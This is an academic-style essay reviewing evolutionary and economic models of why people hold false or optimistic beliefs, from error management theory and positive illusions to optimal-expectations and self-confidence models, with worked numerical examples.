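Suppose an animal sees a long, thin shape in the grass and has a credence of p that it is a snake. Jumping away from a stick wastes effort, at a cost of C1. Failing to jump away from a snake costs C2. Ignoring the shape has an expected cost of p × C2, and jumping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1. Jumping is therefore better when

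p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If a false alarm means a loss of 1 and a bite means a loss of 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.01. Suppose that 5% of such shapes are snakes and that the animal's credence is 0.05. The average loss is 5 from ignoring a shape and 0.95 from jumping, so the animal should jump every time. In a hundred encounters it will jump away from about 95 sticks. Its beliefs are perfectly accurate, though an observer might conclude that it mistakes sticks for snakes.

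McKay and Efferson (2010) develop this objection in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. As with the driver who packs an umbrella, the behaviour can be explained by one error being more harmful than the other, which is not by itself a reason to expect biased beliefs. McKay and Dennett note that equal stakes would reveal the person's real opinion. Someone who looks both ways before crossing an almost certainly empty road would still bet that no car was coming if they had to bet their life one way or the other.

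Distorting the belief as well can make things worse, because the animal then counts the harm of a bite twice. Suppose that only 1 in 500 shapes is a snake. An animal with accurate beliefs has a credence of 0.002 that a shape is a snake, which is below the threshold for jumping, so it rightly ignores the shape. If a bias multiplies the odds it assigns to a snake by ten, its credence rises to almost 0.02 and it jumps. It loses nearly 1 on average with each jump, when it would have lost only 0.2 by ignoring the shape.

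### When caution is not enough

A distorted belief could still be useful if the animal cannot adjust its threshold for jumping. Suppose it jumps only when it thinks a snake is more likely than not. If missing a snake is 100 times as bad as jumping needlessly, it should jump whenever the odds of a snake are better than 1 to 100. Overestimating the odds by a factor of 100 would compensate for the fixed threshold and make it jump in exactly the right cases.

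Evolution might well produce such a combination, since it modifies what already exists and cannot redesign an animal from scratch. Haselton and Buss, replying to McKay and Dennett, point out that humans may have sweat glands even though dogs cool themselves by panting. Similarly, a cautious policy could have solved a problem, but that does not show that it did. They are right, but this means that we cannot tell from error management alone whether a bias is in the belief or in the decision.

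Experiments could help to distinguish a distorted belief from a bold policy based on an accurate belief. If a man's estimate of a woman's interest is distorted, he should still overestimate it when he is paid only for accuracy and has nothing to gain from approaching her. If he is following a bold policy, his estimate should be accurate.

A misbelief could also be useful if it has effects that a policy does not. Haselton and Buss suggest that a man who believes a woman is interested may be less anxious about rejection, and that his confidence may make her interested. McKay and Dennett find the effect on the woman more promising than the effect on anxiety, because it is unclear why selection would produce a fear of rejection and then a false belief to calm it. Joshua Ackerman, Jenessa Shapiro and Jon Maner make a similar suggestion about women who underestimate men's commitment. These women's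 doubts may lead suitors to invest more in courtship than they would if the women judged them accurately. In both cases the claimed benefit depends on how someone else responds, and showing that one error is more harmful than the other does not establish that benefit.

### Supernatural watchers

Dominic Johnson and Jesse Bering have used error management to explain religion. They argue that selfishness became riskier once humans had language, because witnesses could tell others what they had seen. If getting caught did people far more harm than passing up a chance to cheat, they were better off overestimating the risk of getting caught. People who believed that gods or spirits punish wrongdoing would have overestimated it.

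McKay and Dennett respond that selection could have made people overestimate the risk without believing in gods, or could have left their estimates accurate and made them cautious. Johnson replies that supernatural beliefs may have been easier to evolve, since people already tended to explain events by unseen minds. He adds that religion takes a great deal of time and resources, and that selection should have removed it unless it brought larger benefits.

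The experimental evidence is hard to interpret. Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan had people unscramble sentences, and those whose sentences included religious words such as "God" and "prophet" gave more money to a stranger in an anonymous game. But words such as "civic" and "contract" had a similar effect, so perhaps any reminder of good behaviour would have worked. In another study, Bering and colleagues told some students that people had seen a ghost in the testing room. These students were less willing to cheat on a computer task, but the researchers did not record whether the students believed in ghosts.

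That omission matters because people can react to things they do not believe. Visitors to the glass-floored walkway above the Grand Canyon may tremble while knowing they are safe. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls this kind of automatic, belief-like reaction an alief. If the ghost story worked the same way, it changed behaviour without changing belief, and the experiment is not evidence for an adaptive misbelief.

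McKay and Dennett conclude that religious belief is more likely to be a by-product. Humans may have evolved to detect other agents too readily because, as the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie put it, it is better to mistake a boulder for a bear than a bear for a boulder. This tendency could lead to belief in invisible agents even if that belief was not itself useful. Sperber (2009), in *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs*, similarly thinks that the false beliefs people acquire from one another mostly come from the limitations of mechanisms that are working normally, and that few if any are adaptations.

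### Separating costs, biases and imitation

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, compare three explanations of why people make mistakes. People may sensibly make some errors more often because those errors are now less harmful than others. They may have biases that evolved because some errors were more harmful than others in the past. Or they may copy common choices, including bad ones. The explanations are compatible, so the researchers studied them in all combinations, with a mathematical model and a behavioural experiment.

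In Efferson and colleagues' model, the world is in one of two states, 0 or 1. A series of people each receive a private signal about the state and then make a choice that others can observe. The researchers can change how harmful each of the two errors is, add a bias, or let people learn from others' choices.

A simple case shows how far a bias can mislead people in a world like this. Let state 1 be danger, and suppose there is none. Signals are correct with probability q, which is above one half, so false warnings arrive with probability 1 − q. A bias that people don't know they have raises the probability that they perceive a warning to 1 − q + α.

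A person whose credence in danger is p expects a warning with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1 − q + (2q − 1)p.

If warnings came exactly this often, Bayesian updating would leave the person's credence unchanged on average. If they come more often, the average credence rises, even though there is no danger. This happens when α is greater than (2q − 1)p, or equivalently when

p < α / (2q − 1).

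With q = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.8, or 1/8. Someone with a credence of 0.05 expects warnings 14% of the time but perceives them 20% of the time, so after one signal their credence rises to about 0.07 on average. Someone who starts at 0.5 expects warnings half the time but also perceives them only 20% of the time, so their credence falls to 0.26 on average. If every generation took the average credence of the previous one as its prior, the population's credence in the danger would settle at 1/8, even though the danger did not exist.

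An individual who keeps collecting signals does much better. Each warning multiplies the odds of danger by nine, and each all-clear divides them by nine. Since this person perceives four all-clears for every warning, their credence in danger eventually approaches zero. The bias would mislead them permanently only if it made warnings more common than all-clears, which requires α above 0.4. Whether a modest bias does lasting damage therefore depends on how people pass on what they have learned.

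Efferson and colleagues likewise found that a bias can distort beliefs, but beliefs often move in the right direction unless the bias is strong. Copying others could make errors widespread in some populations, but only when the two possible mistakes were equally harmful and no bias favoured either choice.

As expected, when errors carried unequal penalties in the experiment, participants made more of the lightly penalised errors and fewer of the heavily penalised ones. The researchers also used a prime, a cue meant to activate the tendency to detect agents too readily, but it had no detectable effect on choices. The prime may have been too weak, so this is limited evidence against an evolved bias. But the experiment does show how much seemingly biased behaviour current penalties can produce without distorted beliefs. Efferson and colleagues also conclude that even a real bias may be difficult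 to detect in people's choices.

### Useful systems and useless errors

McKay and Dennett think that many misbeliefs are like the false alarms of an oversensitive smoke detector. Such a detector is better than one that misses fires, but its false alarms are not useful in themselves, and a detector that caught every fire without them would be better still. Similarly, the system that produces these misbeliefs may be an adaptation, but the errors are a side effect of it.

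They give the same explanation for the placebo effect, in which patients improve after a treatment with no active ingredient. If the body can heal itself, it is puzzling that it waits for a fake pill. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that a full immune response uses a lot of the body's resources, so the body holds some back until there are signs that it is safe to use them. Medical care is usually such a sign. On this account, selection favoured responding to real signs of safety, and a sham treatment triggers the same response, much as an artificial sweetener satisfies a taste for sugar. The patient's false belief about the pill is helpful, but selection did not favour forming it.

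Delusions raise a further problem, because what comforts a person need not help them reproduce. McKay and Dennett describe a musician whose partner left him after he was paralysed in a car crash. He came to believe that she was still faithful, and his doctor thought the delusion protected him from despair. McKay and Dennett suggest that the mind may have something like a shear pin, a part of a boat's engine designed to snap when the propeller hits something so that more expensive parts survive. Under extreme stress, the mental equivalent would break and let in beliefs that the person would normally reject. They do not think the evidence establishes that such a mechanism exists. The musician also had severe head injuries, so brain damage may have caused his delusion, and the comfort it gave him may have been incidental.

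### Why McKay and Dennett keep positive illusions

The only candidates that pass McKay and Dennett's tests are positive illusions, such as an unrealistic hope of recovery. McKay and Dennett think these illusions can be useful in themselves, because they change what people do or how their bodies respond to stress. Their evidence includes studies in which unrealistically hopeful patients lived longer.

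Their argument also covers beliefs about other people. In one study they cite, 95% of participants rated their partner above the average partner for intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and sense of humour. A flattering view of a partner could keep a couple together while their children are young, and a flattering view of a child could encourage parents to look after it. This benefit would come from the affection that the belief supports, so caution about errors does not explain it.

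The journal published the article with replies from other researchers, several of whom doubted that positive illusions are as common as McKay and Dennett suppose. Edward Cokely and Adam Feltz pointed out that most people can be better than average. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the average is one accident each, and nine of the ten drivers are safer than that. McKay and Dennett replied that most people also rate themselves above average on traits that are distributed more evenly. Justin Kruger, Steven Chan and Neal Roese raised a more serious objection. A general tendency to flatter oneself would explain why people overrate themselves at easy tasks such as using a computer mouse, but not why they underrate themselves at hard ones such as programming a computer.

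Other critics questioned whether positive illusions are beliefs at all. The philosopher Owen Flanagan noted that a boxer can think that he might win, hope that he will, and boast that he will, without misjudging his chances. Keith Frankish distinguished belief from acceptance, which means choosing to treat something as true for some purpose. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it, and patients may adopt a hopeful outlook in the same way. Frankish suggested paying people increasing amounts for accurate judgments of themselves. If their opinions became more modest as the payment rose, they had probably been accepting the flattering view rather than believing it. McKay and Dennett agreed that this test was worth doing.

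Even if the illusions are real beliefs, they might not have evolved because they were beneficial. Carol Dweck noted that they are weaker or absent in some East Asian cultures. She argued that evolution is more likely to have equipped children to learn whatever beliefs suit their surroundings, since a belief that helps in one culture may be harmful in another. McKay and Dennett replied that cultures can also evolve and spread different useful illusions in different places. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to test, because both the presence and the absence of an illusion would fit it.

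The psychologist Gary Marcus thought that positive illusions might come from confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, which also affect opinions unrelated to the self, such as those about capital punishment. McKay and Dennett replied that a by-product can become an adaptation if its benefits help to preserve the mechanism behind it. That would explain why selection tolerates confirmation bias, but it would not show that selection shaped the illusions themselves, as McKay and Dennett's own conditions require.

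Ruth Millikan, whose work on biological function McKay and Dennett build on, asked why people should need false beliefs to motivate them. If trying harder is beneficial, selection could have made people do so without such beliefs. She compared motivating illusions to steroids, which improve performance but are not good for the athlete. She also doubted that living longer always helps pass on a person's genes. In some circumstances, a dying person might have left more descendants by using less of their relatives' food and care.

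Millikan's question about effort is the same one that arises for error management about caution. McKay and Dennett can answer that evolution does not always find the best design, but then they need evidence that the better design was unavailable in this case. Positive illusions remain their best candidate for adaptive false beliefs, but nobody has shown that selection produced them.

Gjersoe and Hood (2009), in *On the adaptive advantage of always being right*, suggest that overconfidence in one's own theories may also be adaptive. When asked to balance blocks with hidden weights, four-year-olds and eight-year-olds succeed but six-year-olds fail. The youngest children treat each block separately, while the six-year-olds seem to have a theory that blocks balance in the middle, and they keep applying it when it fails. Gjersoe and Hood argue that this stubbornness helps because a child who keeps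 a simple theory can later notice what it gets wrong and build a better one. This looks more like a real belief than many positive illusions do, since the children repeatedly act on it even though it makes them fail. However, the benefit might come from testing a theory thoroughly before giving it up, which a child could do without being sure of it.

### Overconfidence in contests

Dominic Johnson and the political scientist James Fowler built a model in which overconfidence evolves without making anyone stronger or more determined. Two individuals want the same resource, which is worth r. Each decides whether to claim it:

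- If neither claims it, neither gets anything.
- If only one claims it, that individual gets r without a fight.
- If both claim it, they fight. Each pays a cost c, and the stronger one gets r.

In Johnson and Fowler's model, individuals compete for a resource and judge their opponent's strength with some error. They may also misjudge their own strength, and an overconfident individual overestimates it by a fixed amount. Each individual claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger than its opponent. Those who do better leave more descendants, who inherit their level of confidence. Johnson and Fowler found that populations tend to become overconfident as long as the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting. Unbiased individuals prevail only under limited conditions.

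The reason becomes clear if we work out when claiming is worthwhile. Let a be the probability that the opponent also claims, and w the probability of winning if there is a fight. The expected payoff from claiming is

(1 − a)r + a(wr − c),

and the payoff from not claiming is zero. If the opponent is certain to claim, then a = 1 and claiming pays whenever w is greater than c/r. For a resource worth four times the cost of a fight, that means any chance of winning above 25%. But an unbiased individual in the model claims only if it thinks that it is stronger, which means roughly a 50% chance. It gives up many contests that are worth entering. An overconfident individual enters more of them and does better.

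Overconfidence has a further advantage when opponents sometimes back down. If they do so half the time and r is again four times c, an individual who would lose every fight still gains from claiming, because it receives 4c half the time and loses c the other half, for an average gain of 1.5c. As overconfidence spreads, fewer opponents back down and this advantage shrinks. But if r is only 1.25 times c and the opponent is certain to claim, claiming is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 80%, and individuals would do better to underestimate themselves.

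Overconfidence is favoured only when individuals are uncertain about their opponents' strength. If everyone could see exactly who was stronger, an overconfident individual would start fights it was bound to lose against opponents who knew they would win.

One objection is that accurate individuals could do just as well by claiming a resource whenever their chance of winning is above 25%, rather than only when they think they are stronger. They would then enter the same contests as overconfident individuals without holding a false belief. They would also cope better when the stakes vary, because they could take more risk for a more valuable resource, while a fixed amount of overconfidence is too little for some contests or too much for others.

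Johnson and Fowler's result therefore depends on the rule they gave their individuals. Overconfidence corrects a rule that is too timid, just as an inflated fear of snakes corrects an animal that jumps only when a snake is more likely than not. Their model shows that overconfidence can spread in a population stuck with such a rule, but it is weak evidence that human overconfidence evolved this way, because people evidently can take stakes into account. The case for a false belief would be stronger if confidence did something a bold rule could not, such as frightening opponents who can tell a sincere belief from a bluff.

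### Mistaken theories that survive selection

The misbeliefs so far have concerned single facts, such as whether a shape is a snake or which of two rivals is stronger. People also hold general theories of how their actions lead to results, and these theories affect what evidence they come across. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani studied which mistaken theories can persist. In their model, each generation uses its theories to interpret data left by the previous generation and then chooses what to do. Theories that lead to better actions become more common, whether or not they fit the data better.

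Suppose, for example, that a village can fish at a near, a middle or a distant ground. The actual daily catches are 5, 6 and 2. The villagers' theory predicts 5, 8 and 2, so everyone goes to the middle ground. They catch 6 instead of the 8 they expected, but they have still chosen the best ground.

Now a few villagers adopt a new theory that catches rise steadily with distance, from 5 to 6 to 7. It predicts the catch at the middle ground exactly, and since nearly all the village's records come from there, it fits the data better than the old theory. But its followers go to the distant ground, where they catch only 2. Other villagers see them doing badly and do not copy them. The old theory therefore survives, although it is false and fits the data less well.

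Fudenberg and Lanzani showed that a mistaken theory can resist competitors in this way when a better fit to the existing data leads to worse actions. A theory may resist every rival that differs from it only in small details and still lose to one that drops a basic assumption, such as the independence of two causes. In the village, a theory that got all three catches right would lead to the same choice as the old one, so it would have no advantage. The old theory becomes vulnerable if conditions change so that its error affects where people fish. If the catch at the middle ground fell to 4, villagers who still expected 8 would keep going there, while those who had learned the true figures would move to the near ground and catch more.

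The villagers' theory survives, but it is not an adaptive belief in the full sense. It succeeds because it leads people to choose the middle ground, as a true theory also would. Selection has kept a theory that is good enough for the choices people face, and the error remains because it does them no harm.

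## Economic models of beliefs chosen for their benefits

Evolutionary models explain beliefs by their effects on earlier generations. Economists have more often asked which beliefs would be best for a person now, if some part of the mind could choose them. Their two main arguments for hopeful beliefs are that such beliefs feel good and that they keep people working.

George Akerlof and William Dickens proposed an early and influential model in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash, such as "I am sensible" and "I took a dangerous job". In the model, workers judge the hazards correctly when they choose an industry, and some accept a dangerous job for the higher pay. When they later have a chance to buy safety equipment, they may play down the danger to avoid feeling afraid, and so see no reason to buy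 it.

Suppose an accident would cost a worker 100, the true risk is 10%, and equipment costing 6 would prevent it. The worker buys the equipment only if he thinks the risk is at least 6%. If the worry caused by believing the risk is 6% is equivalent to a loss of 3, he does best to believe it and buy the equipment, because the total of 9 is less than the expected loss of 10 from going without. He still underestimates the true risk of 10%, because a higher estimate would add worry without adding protection. But if the worry is equivalent to a loss of 5, the total is 11, and he does better to believe the job is safe and take the risk.

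Akerlof and Dickens used the model to argue for safety laws. If a law made this worker buy the equipment, he would pay 6 and could stop worrying. He might vote for such a law before taking the job, because workers in the model foresee that they will deceive themselves.

Workers do not seem to deny hazards altogether. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which 24% of those in the safest industries called their jobs dangerous, compared with 100% in industries such as logging and meat products. However, workers who call their jobs dangerous can still underestimate the risk.

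### Optimal expectations

Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or distress people feel now because of what they expect later. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) argue in *Optimal Expectations* that mainstream models are inconsistent to omit it, because their agents care enough about the future to plan for it but don't enjoy looking forward to it.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the agent takes its beliefs as given and decides at each date how much to spend, save or invest to maximise what they call felicity. Felicity is the lifetime utility the agent expects, including memories of past consumption, enjoyment of present consumption and anticipation of future consumption. The same beliefs determine both actions and feelings, so the agent can't enjoy expecting to be rich tomorrow while saving like someone who expects to be poor.

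The beliefs themselves maximise well-being, which is the agent's average felicity over a lifetime:

W = E[(1/T) × Σ Ê_t(U)]

The sum runs over all T periods. U is the lifetime utility that results from the agent's choices. Ê_t is the expectation at time t under the agent's beliefs, and E is the expectation under the true probabilities. Beliefs therefore determine how happy the agent feels in each situation, and the true probabilities determine how often each situation occurs.

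Brunnermeier and Parker place four restrictions on the beliefs:

- The probabilities of everything that could happen next add up to one.
- No probability is negative.
- The probability of a series of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it.
- Anything that is truly impossible has a probability of zero.

Under the last restriction, someone can be sure of winning a lottery only if they have a ticket. The third restriction requires the agent to update by Bayes' rule, so all the bias is in the prior, as it was for the farmer whose wish for rain raised the prior probability of rain.

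In this model, the only benefit of bias is that it makes the agent feel better. Its effects on the agent's actions are always harmful, because accurate beliefs would lead to the actions that maximise well-being.

### Why a small bias costs little

A simplified example, not taken from Brunnermeier and Parker's paper, illustrates the trade-off. An agent picks a stake a in a project and receives aθ − a²/2, where θ is uncertain. The true mean of θ is 1, but the agent believes it is m. The agent expects to receive am − a²/2, which is highest when a = m, so a more hopeful agent stakes more.

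With a stake of m, the agent expects m²/2 but on average receives m − m²/2. If anticipation has a weight of 0.2, well-being is

m − m²/2 + 0.2 × m²/2 = m − 0.4m².

This is highest when m = 1.25.

| Believed mean | Real outcome | Weighted anticipation | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 1.05 | 0.499 | 0.110 | 0.609 |
| 1.25 | 0.469 | 0.156 | 0.625 |
| 1.50 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.600 |

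If the agent overestimates the mean by a small amount b, the real outcome falls by b²/2 while weighted anticipation rises by 0.2b + 0.1b². For b = 0.05, the gain is about eight times the loss. The loss is small because an accurate agent chooses the best stake, and a slight move away from it barely changes the real outcome. Anticipation does not peak at the accurate belief, so it rises as soon as the agent overestimates the mean. As the bias grows, the loss increases relative to the gain, and at m = 1.5 the two are equal, so the agent is no better off than with an accurate belief.

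Whether the optimistic bias benefits the agent depends on what we count. Optimism lowers the agent's earnings, so it is harmful if we count only those.

The best belief also depends heavily on the weight given to anticipation. If the weight is w, the best belief is 1/(1 − w). With a weight of one half, the agent should believe that the mean is 2, and the real outcome falls to zero. With a weight of one, there is no limit to how optimistic the agent should be. Brunnermeier and Parker give anticipation and outcomes equal weight in their investment problem, but they also assume that utility falls extremely steeply as consumption approaches zero, which stops investors from holding beliefs that would lead them to risk everything.

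### Investing, gambling and saving

In the investment problem, a person divides their money between a safe asset and a risky one. If the risky asset has the higher average return, someone with accurate beliefs buys some of it. Someone with optimal expectations either buys more or bets against it, and in both cases overestimates how well their position will do.

Bets with long odds are especially attractive. A person who buys a lottery ticket with one chance in a thousand of winning can imagine that the chance is much higher, while a person betting against the ticket can be only slightly more optimistic than the truth, by treating the chance as zero. Brunnermeier and Parker show that, for some utility functions and long enough odds, people will make such bets even though they lose money on average. This fits racetrack betting, where horses with longer odds give bettors a lower average return.

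The model also explains why people with the same tastes and information might bet against each other. In one example, the true probability that a risky asset does well is 0.75. In equilibrium, 78% of investors believe the probability is 0.82 and buy the asset, while 22% believe it is 0.38 and bet against it. Both beliefs give the same well-being. If all investors had accurate beliefs, they would not trade.

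In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people with uncertain incomes overestimate what they will earn and spend too much when young. On average they earn less than they expected, so they cut back, and they blame bad luck each time. Brunnermeier and Parker point out that households say they want their consumption to rise over their lives, but it tends to stay flat or fall. However, impatience could also lead people to save less than they intended.

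In the fully solved version of the model, people are completely certain about their future income, which is unrealistic. But the bias shrinks when more is at stake. People with very long lives ahead of them save almost as much as they would with accurate beliefs. People turn down fair insurance if their income is only slightly risky, but if it is very risky, they become more realistic and accept. They may then start out less happy than people who were never offered insurance, because accepting it means taking the risk seriously.

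### Confidence as a way to keep up effort

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a drawback of optimism is that it changes what people do. Bénabou and Tirole's *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* concentrates on people who tend to give up too easily, for whom this change in behavior is the main benefit. The paper also mentions that confidence can be pleasant and can help convince others.

These people are present-biased, meaning they give extra weight to whatever is immediate. For example, a student is deciding on Sunday whether to start a project on Monday. Success would add 100 to her utility and the effort would subtract 30. Both are in the future, so she wants to start if her chance of success is above 0.3. But on Monday the effort is immediate and the later reward counts for only half as much, so she will start only if she thinks her chance is above 0.6.

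If her chance of success is 0.5 and she knows it, she will give up on a project that, on Sunday, she wanted to do. If she instead believes it is 0.65, she will work and gain 20 on average, judged by her preferences on Sunday. But if her real chance is only 0.2, the same belief leads her to take on a project that loses her 10 on average.

This can make it sensible to avoid information, even for someone who would interpret it perfectly. Suppose the student's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, and she could take a test to find out which. Without the test, she thinks her chance is 0.65, so she works and gains 35 on average. With the test, she works only if the result is good, so her average gain is 30. But if the two possible chances were 0.25 and 1, the test would be worth taking, because a bad result would lead her to avoid a project she should not attempt. Bénabou and Tirole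 use the same reasoning to explain why people sometimes sabotage themselves, for example by drinking before an exam. A bad result is then weak evidence about their ability.

People often cannot avoid bad news, but they may be able to forget it. In Bénabou and Tirole's main model, a person who receives bad news can make it less likely that they will remember it, perhaps by dwelling on praise or staying away from reminders. They cannot invent good news. Later, they know that they tend to forget bad news, so they do not fully trust a clean record. If q is the probability that there was no bad news, and λ is the probability of remembering bad news, the probability that a clean record is genuine is

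q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)).

Suppose that 20% of people have a 0.9 chance of success, and that the other 80% have a 0.4 chance and receive bad news about it. If three-quarters of those who receive bad news forget it, 60% of the population will have forgotten bad news and 20% will never have received any. Since people in these two groups all remember no bad news, each sees a 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, probability of being in the group with the higher chance, and estimates their own chance of success at 0.525. The population average is 0.5, so 80% of people think they are above average, although only 20% are.

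Yet the average bias is zero, because three-fifths of the population overestimate their chances by 0.125 and one-fifth underestimate them by 0.375. Bayesian updating is therefore compatible with a survey in which most people think they are above average. Bénabou and Tirole accept that real people may be less wary of their own memories, which would produce optimism on average.

Able people lose out here because they cannot tell that their clean record is genuine, and their self-doubt may lead them to turn down projects they should attempt. Self-deception can therefore leave people worse off on average than honesty, and they may be unable to stop. Someone who habitually forgets bad news learns to distrust good memories, so forgetting one more failure carries little risk of overconfidence. But someone who is usually honest trusts a clean record, so forgetting a failure could make them dangerously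 confident. Each habit can therefore persist once established, and people with the same abilities and tastes can settle into different ones.

### When pessimism is best

Confidence can reduce effort as well as increase it. A student who only needs to pass may stop working once she thinks she is good enough to do so. Bénabou and Tirole show that people in this position may benefit from playing down their past successes, a strategy psychologists call defensive pessimism.

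Pessimism can also protect people from disappointment. *Optimistic versus Pessimistic* (Chen, 2013) adds loss aversion to Brunnermeier and Parker's approach. In this model, people compare what happens with what they expected, and falling short hurts more than exceeding expectations by the same amount pleases. Hope is enjoyable beforehand but makes a bad result more painful.

In a simplified version, a person has a true chance p of winning a prize worth 1 and believes the chance is q. She gets q units of pleasure now from looking forward to it. If she wins, she later enjoys a pleasant surprise of 1 − q. If she loses, she feels a disappointment of q, which counts double. Later feelings have a weight of δ compared with present ones. Raising q by a small amount adds that amount to her pleasure now and takes away δ(2 − p) times as much later, so optimism is worthwhile when

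δ(2 − p) < 1.

If δ is 0.75, she should be optimistic when her true chance is above two-thirds and pessimistic when it is below. If her chance is one half, she should be optimistic while δ is below two-thirds and pessimistic once it rises above that as the result gets closer. When later feelings count as much as present ones, pessimism is better unless she is certain to win.

Chen cites a study in which students lowered their forecasts of their exam marks as results day approached. The model predicts this, although anxiety might also have reminded them of their mistakes without serving any purpose. The model can explain either optimism or pessimism if researchers are free to choose how much people dread disappointment, so a proper test would have to measure that dread separately.

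### Who does the choosing?

Elster's objection to planning one's own errors applies to the earlier example. Nobody could deliberately choose to believe that m = 1.25, because working out that this is the best belief requires knowing that the true mean is 1.

Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the process is "hard-wired and subconscious". They suggest that people may approach problems with too much hope and then think harder when a mistake would be serious. This requires less knowledge than the mathematics implies, because people can often see how much is at stake before they know the odds. In the earlier example, the best belief is always 1.25 times the true mean, so the agent could form it by habitually adding a quarter to an honest estimate. But some part of the mind would still have to make the honest estimate, and the habit would produce the wrong belief where the payoffs worked differently.

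Bénabou and Tirole avoid the paradox by having the person know the bad news when it arrives but forget it by the time they act. In his lectures *Croyances Individuelles*, Bénabou (2017) stresses that people in such models can only influence what they notice, how they interpret it and what they remember, and are not free to choose their beliefs. This seems much closer to how people deceive themselves, and it fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

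In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) makes the honest estimate an explicit part of the theory. He proposes that the mind first unconsciously uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each hypothesis is. It then works out the expected value of accepting each one and makes the most valuable hypothesis the conscious belief. This is like Pascal's wager, except that Pascal was recommending a way to decide what to believe, while Rigoli is describing what he thinks people already do.

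In one of Rigoli's examples, a person unconsciously gives climate change a 0.2 probability of being real. Accepting that it is real is worth 10 if it is and 2 if it is not, for an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person consciously believes in climate change. Rigoli measures their confidence by the difference between the two expected values, which is 1.6. This measure is not a probability. Oddly, if everything at stake became ten times as valuable, the person would be ten times as confident without any new evidence.

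Rigoli says that his model does not predict general optimism. An oil executive might gain if climate change were a hoax, but he would gain whatever he believed, so this gives him no reason to believe it. Only what he stands to gain or lose by believing it matters. The distinction is useful, but it does not rule out optimism. If the executive enjoys thinking that the climate is stable, that enjoyment depends on his belief and so should count in favour of holding it.

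To support the model, Rigoli cites an experiment in which people estimated the chance that a child would pick a poisonous apple. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could respond to their judgment by building a fence. But they may have exaggerated the danger to make sure he built it, without believing it was that great. Error management theory faces the same difficulty. It holds that our biases evolved because some errors did more harm than others, while Rigoli thinks the brain weighs the potential harm from errors afresh in each situation. His theory therefore predicts that biases will change when incentives change.

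Brunnermeier and Parker's explanation predicts that people will be less biased when bias costs them more. Tests of this prediction have to separate stakes that raise the cost of bias from stakes that only make it more comforting. If an investor can still sell an investment, optimism about it costs her more as the investment grows. But if an employee cannot sell the company shares in her pension, holding more of them makes hope more comforting at no extra cost. Bénabou therefore predicts more denial when people have large investments they cannot withdraw. Paying people to be accurate is a cleaner test, since it raises only the cost of bias. Chen reports that in an experiment by Mayraz, higher payments for accuracy did not make price forecasts less biased, which counts against Brunnermeier and Parker's explanation.

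### Mistaken views of oneself

A flattering belief can also lead people to distorted beliefs that they had no wish to hold. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, model people who underestimate one of their faults and never revise that opinion. They remember what they did but not exactly why, and otherwise they learn by Bayes' rule. When they behave worse than they expected, they explain it in a way that leaves their opinion of themselves intact.

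A smoker might give future harm a weight of 0.5 relative to present enjoyment but think she gives it a weight of 0.8. The number of cigarettes she smokes each day equals the benefit she sees in smoking minus the weighted harm. The benefit she sees is the average of how much she feels like smoking that day, typically 10, and her general opinion of its benefits, which starts out accurate at 10. The harm before weighting is also 10. She expects to smoke 10 − 8 = 2 cigarettes a day but actually smokes 10 − 5 = 5.

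She concludes that smoking must do more for her than she thought, perhaps by helping her to concentrate. She then smokes more, which seems to justify an even higher opinion of it. Her opinion settles at 16. On a typical day she then sees a benefit of 13, so she smokes 13 − 5 = 8 cigarettes. This matches the 16 − 8 = 8 she expects to smoke, so her behaviour no longer surprises her. If she had known her real weight on the future from the start, she would have smoked 5.

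Heidhues and colleagues call this "apparent sophistication", because she predicts her own behaviour perfectly but is wrong about both herself and smoking. Her predictions go wrong when circumstances change. If the harm doubled to 20, she would expect to quit, since 16 − 16 = 0, but she would still smoke 13 − 10 = 3 a day. Researchers who test whether people understand themselves by asking them to predict their usual behaviour could therefore wrongly conclude that they do.

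The smoker's high opinion of smoking protects her view of herself but makes her worse off. Heidhues and colleagues find that such mistakes always do harm in problems like hers, where learning that something is more beneficial is a reason to do more of it every day. But the same mistakes can help people decide when to do something. A person who keeps putting off work may wrongly conclude that they are usually very busy. On an ordinary day they then think they are less busy than usual, so they get on with the work.

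### Telling tastes from beliefs

All these models face the problem that different combinations of tastes and beliefs can lead to the same choice. In the earlier example, an agent who stakes 1.25 may believe that the mean return is 1.25. Or the agent may know that it is 1 and get an extra 0.25 of enjoyment from each unit staked. An observer who knows only the stake cannot tell which is true.

Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, explains why observing what people choose to learn may also not be enough to show that they care about their beliefs. As with the farmer, a Bayesian's possible credences after a test average out to her credence before it. If her pleasure rises in proportion to her credence that she is healthy, she can expect the same pleasure on average whichever test she takes, or if she takes none, so her choice of test will not reveal that she cares about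 the belief.

Brunnermeier and Parker's agents pose a further problem because their beliefs depend on their options. The economist Ran Spiegler, whose criticisms Chen summarises, imagines someone who is willing to take a modest gamble because she has convinced herself that it will pay off. She is then also offered a reckless gamble that pays more in the same circumstances but is ruinous otherwise. If she stayed as hopeful, she would take the reckless gamble, so her best belief is now more realistic, and she takes neither. An option she does not choose has changed her choice between the modest gamble and not gambling, which breaks a basic rule of standard choice theory. This makes the agents' choices harder to interpret, though it is not necessarily a fault in the model, since a dangerous temptation might make real people more careful too.

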